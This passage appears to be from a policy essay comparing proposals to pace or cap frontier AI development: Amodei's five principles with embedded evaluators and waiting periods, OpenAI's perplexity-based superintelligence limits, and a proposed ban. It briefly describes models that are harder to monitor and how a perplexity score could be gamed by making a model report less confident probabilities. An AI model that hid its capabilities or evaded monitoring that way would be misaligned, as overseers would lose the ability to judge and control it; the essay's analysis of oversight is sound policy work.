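2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
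3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safeguards had improved to match.

The waiting period could slow the process considerably but would not stop it. If AI systems produced a new generation every three months, a 90-day wait would halve the pace, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would lengthen each cycle by only about 15%.

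The fifth element is the closest to the Statement. If an agency set the thresholds low and judged safeguards strictly, no one could build a superintelligence until they had good evidence that they could control it. High thresholds would constrain almost no one, and Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be. He also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, although a regulator can't test a model's abilities until someone has built it.

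Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If its lead over Chinese companies is six to 12 months, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently weren't alarmed. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Critics also suspect that strict rules would help established companies by keeping out competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Applying the rules only to the leading companies reduces that problem, though a small firm that grew quickly would then have to comply with all of them at once.

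### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone has to check that any promise to go slowly is kept. Amodei's evaluators would verify that companies follow their own safety practices, and would report incidents. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

The best evidence so far is METR's November report that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of help from AI. The public would probably not have learned this from a company press release, but Anthropic still kept some of the evidence secret.

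Zvi thinks the commitment to employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He gives the companies some credit for letting evaluators in, but says they have trade secrets to protect and that full access is expensive and annoying. He calls the evaluators at OpenAI only "somewhat embedded". He also criticizes written risk reports. He thinks Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law, SB 53, and keeps another that it actually uses, so the documents a law requires may not describe how the company makes its decisions.

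The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make it fix them. AI evaluators currently lack the legal powers those supervisors had and can only object. A law would need to give evaluators the right to see whatever they ask for, protect them if they report a problem, and allow a regulator to stop a training run based on their report.

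### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. OpenAI calls for "evolving limits" that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

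To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. This is a hard test for OpenAI itself, which reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company says how far AI should eventually exceed people is a question "that society must answer", and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

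The thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If there are *N* words with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words of a text, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every model.

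OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is useful because it takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall smoothly as models improve, but it is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far from superintelligent. The score also doesn't reflect how much a model gains from later training on tasks, or from the programs an engineer connects it to. And a company could make a model look worse than it is by having it report less confident probabilities, without changing which word it ranks first. Outsiders would need direct access to the model to prevent this.

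Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman concedes that it is "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI has at least begun to publish its own perplexity scores. It has also accepted the Statement's principle that evidence should come before capability, but its proposal leaves out the law needed to enforce that principle.

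### Whether slowing down is enough

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI dismisses pacing as useless, and Sanders agrees, saying that if you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes instead of easing up on the gas. The reasoning is that companies that slow down are still heading for superintelligence. If nobody learns how to control it in the extra year, the slower pace will only have postponed the disaster, and the companies that profit from continuing will have spent that year judging their own readiness.

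The cliff image fits a system that will certainly escape control. It fits less well if, as Amodei believes, the danger depends on how much alignment research people do first, because then the extra year affects whether disaster happens as well as when. Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he is confident that superintelligence can be built safely, or how he would discover that it can't. Amodei also doesn't make clear whether he would want a full pause if every country joined. His objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and his case against a pause would depend on his other objections.

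The options also differ in what anybody could be made to do:

| Option | What it would enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing by law | Everything, if a company withdraws |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Publicity for broken promises, where the company grants access | Power to stop a training run |
| Amodei's five principles, if Congress enacted them | Tests, a waiting period and blocks on dangerous models | The thresholds, and developers abroad |
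| OpenAI's limits, if laboratories agreed to them | Evidence of safeguards before each step | The first limit, the inspector and the penalty |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A permanent ban and a temporary pause, with prison and dissolution | Developers abroad, unless other countries agree |

Miotti is right that the two voluntary arrangements wouldn't stop a company determined to go ahead. "Useless" seems too harsh for Amodei's law, which would let a regulator block a training run. It isn't clear that any American agency can do that today. A ban would do more, but only if Congress passed it and other countries joined.

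Enforcing a ban and enforcing pacing would take many of the same tools. Governments would need to know where the chips are, and they would need inspectors who can't be turned away and tests that companies can't rig. Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their full agreement, and they warn that verification gets harder the longer governments wait, because chips spread to more places and better methods need fewer of them. A legislature that hasn't decided between a ban and pacing could start with a register of chips, because by the time it decides, it may no longer be able to find them all.
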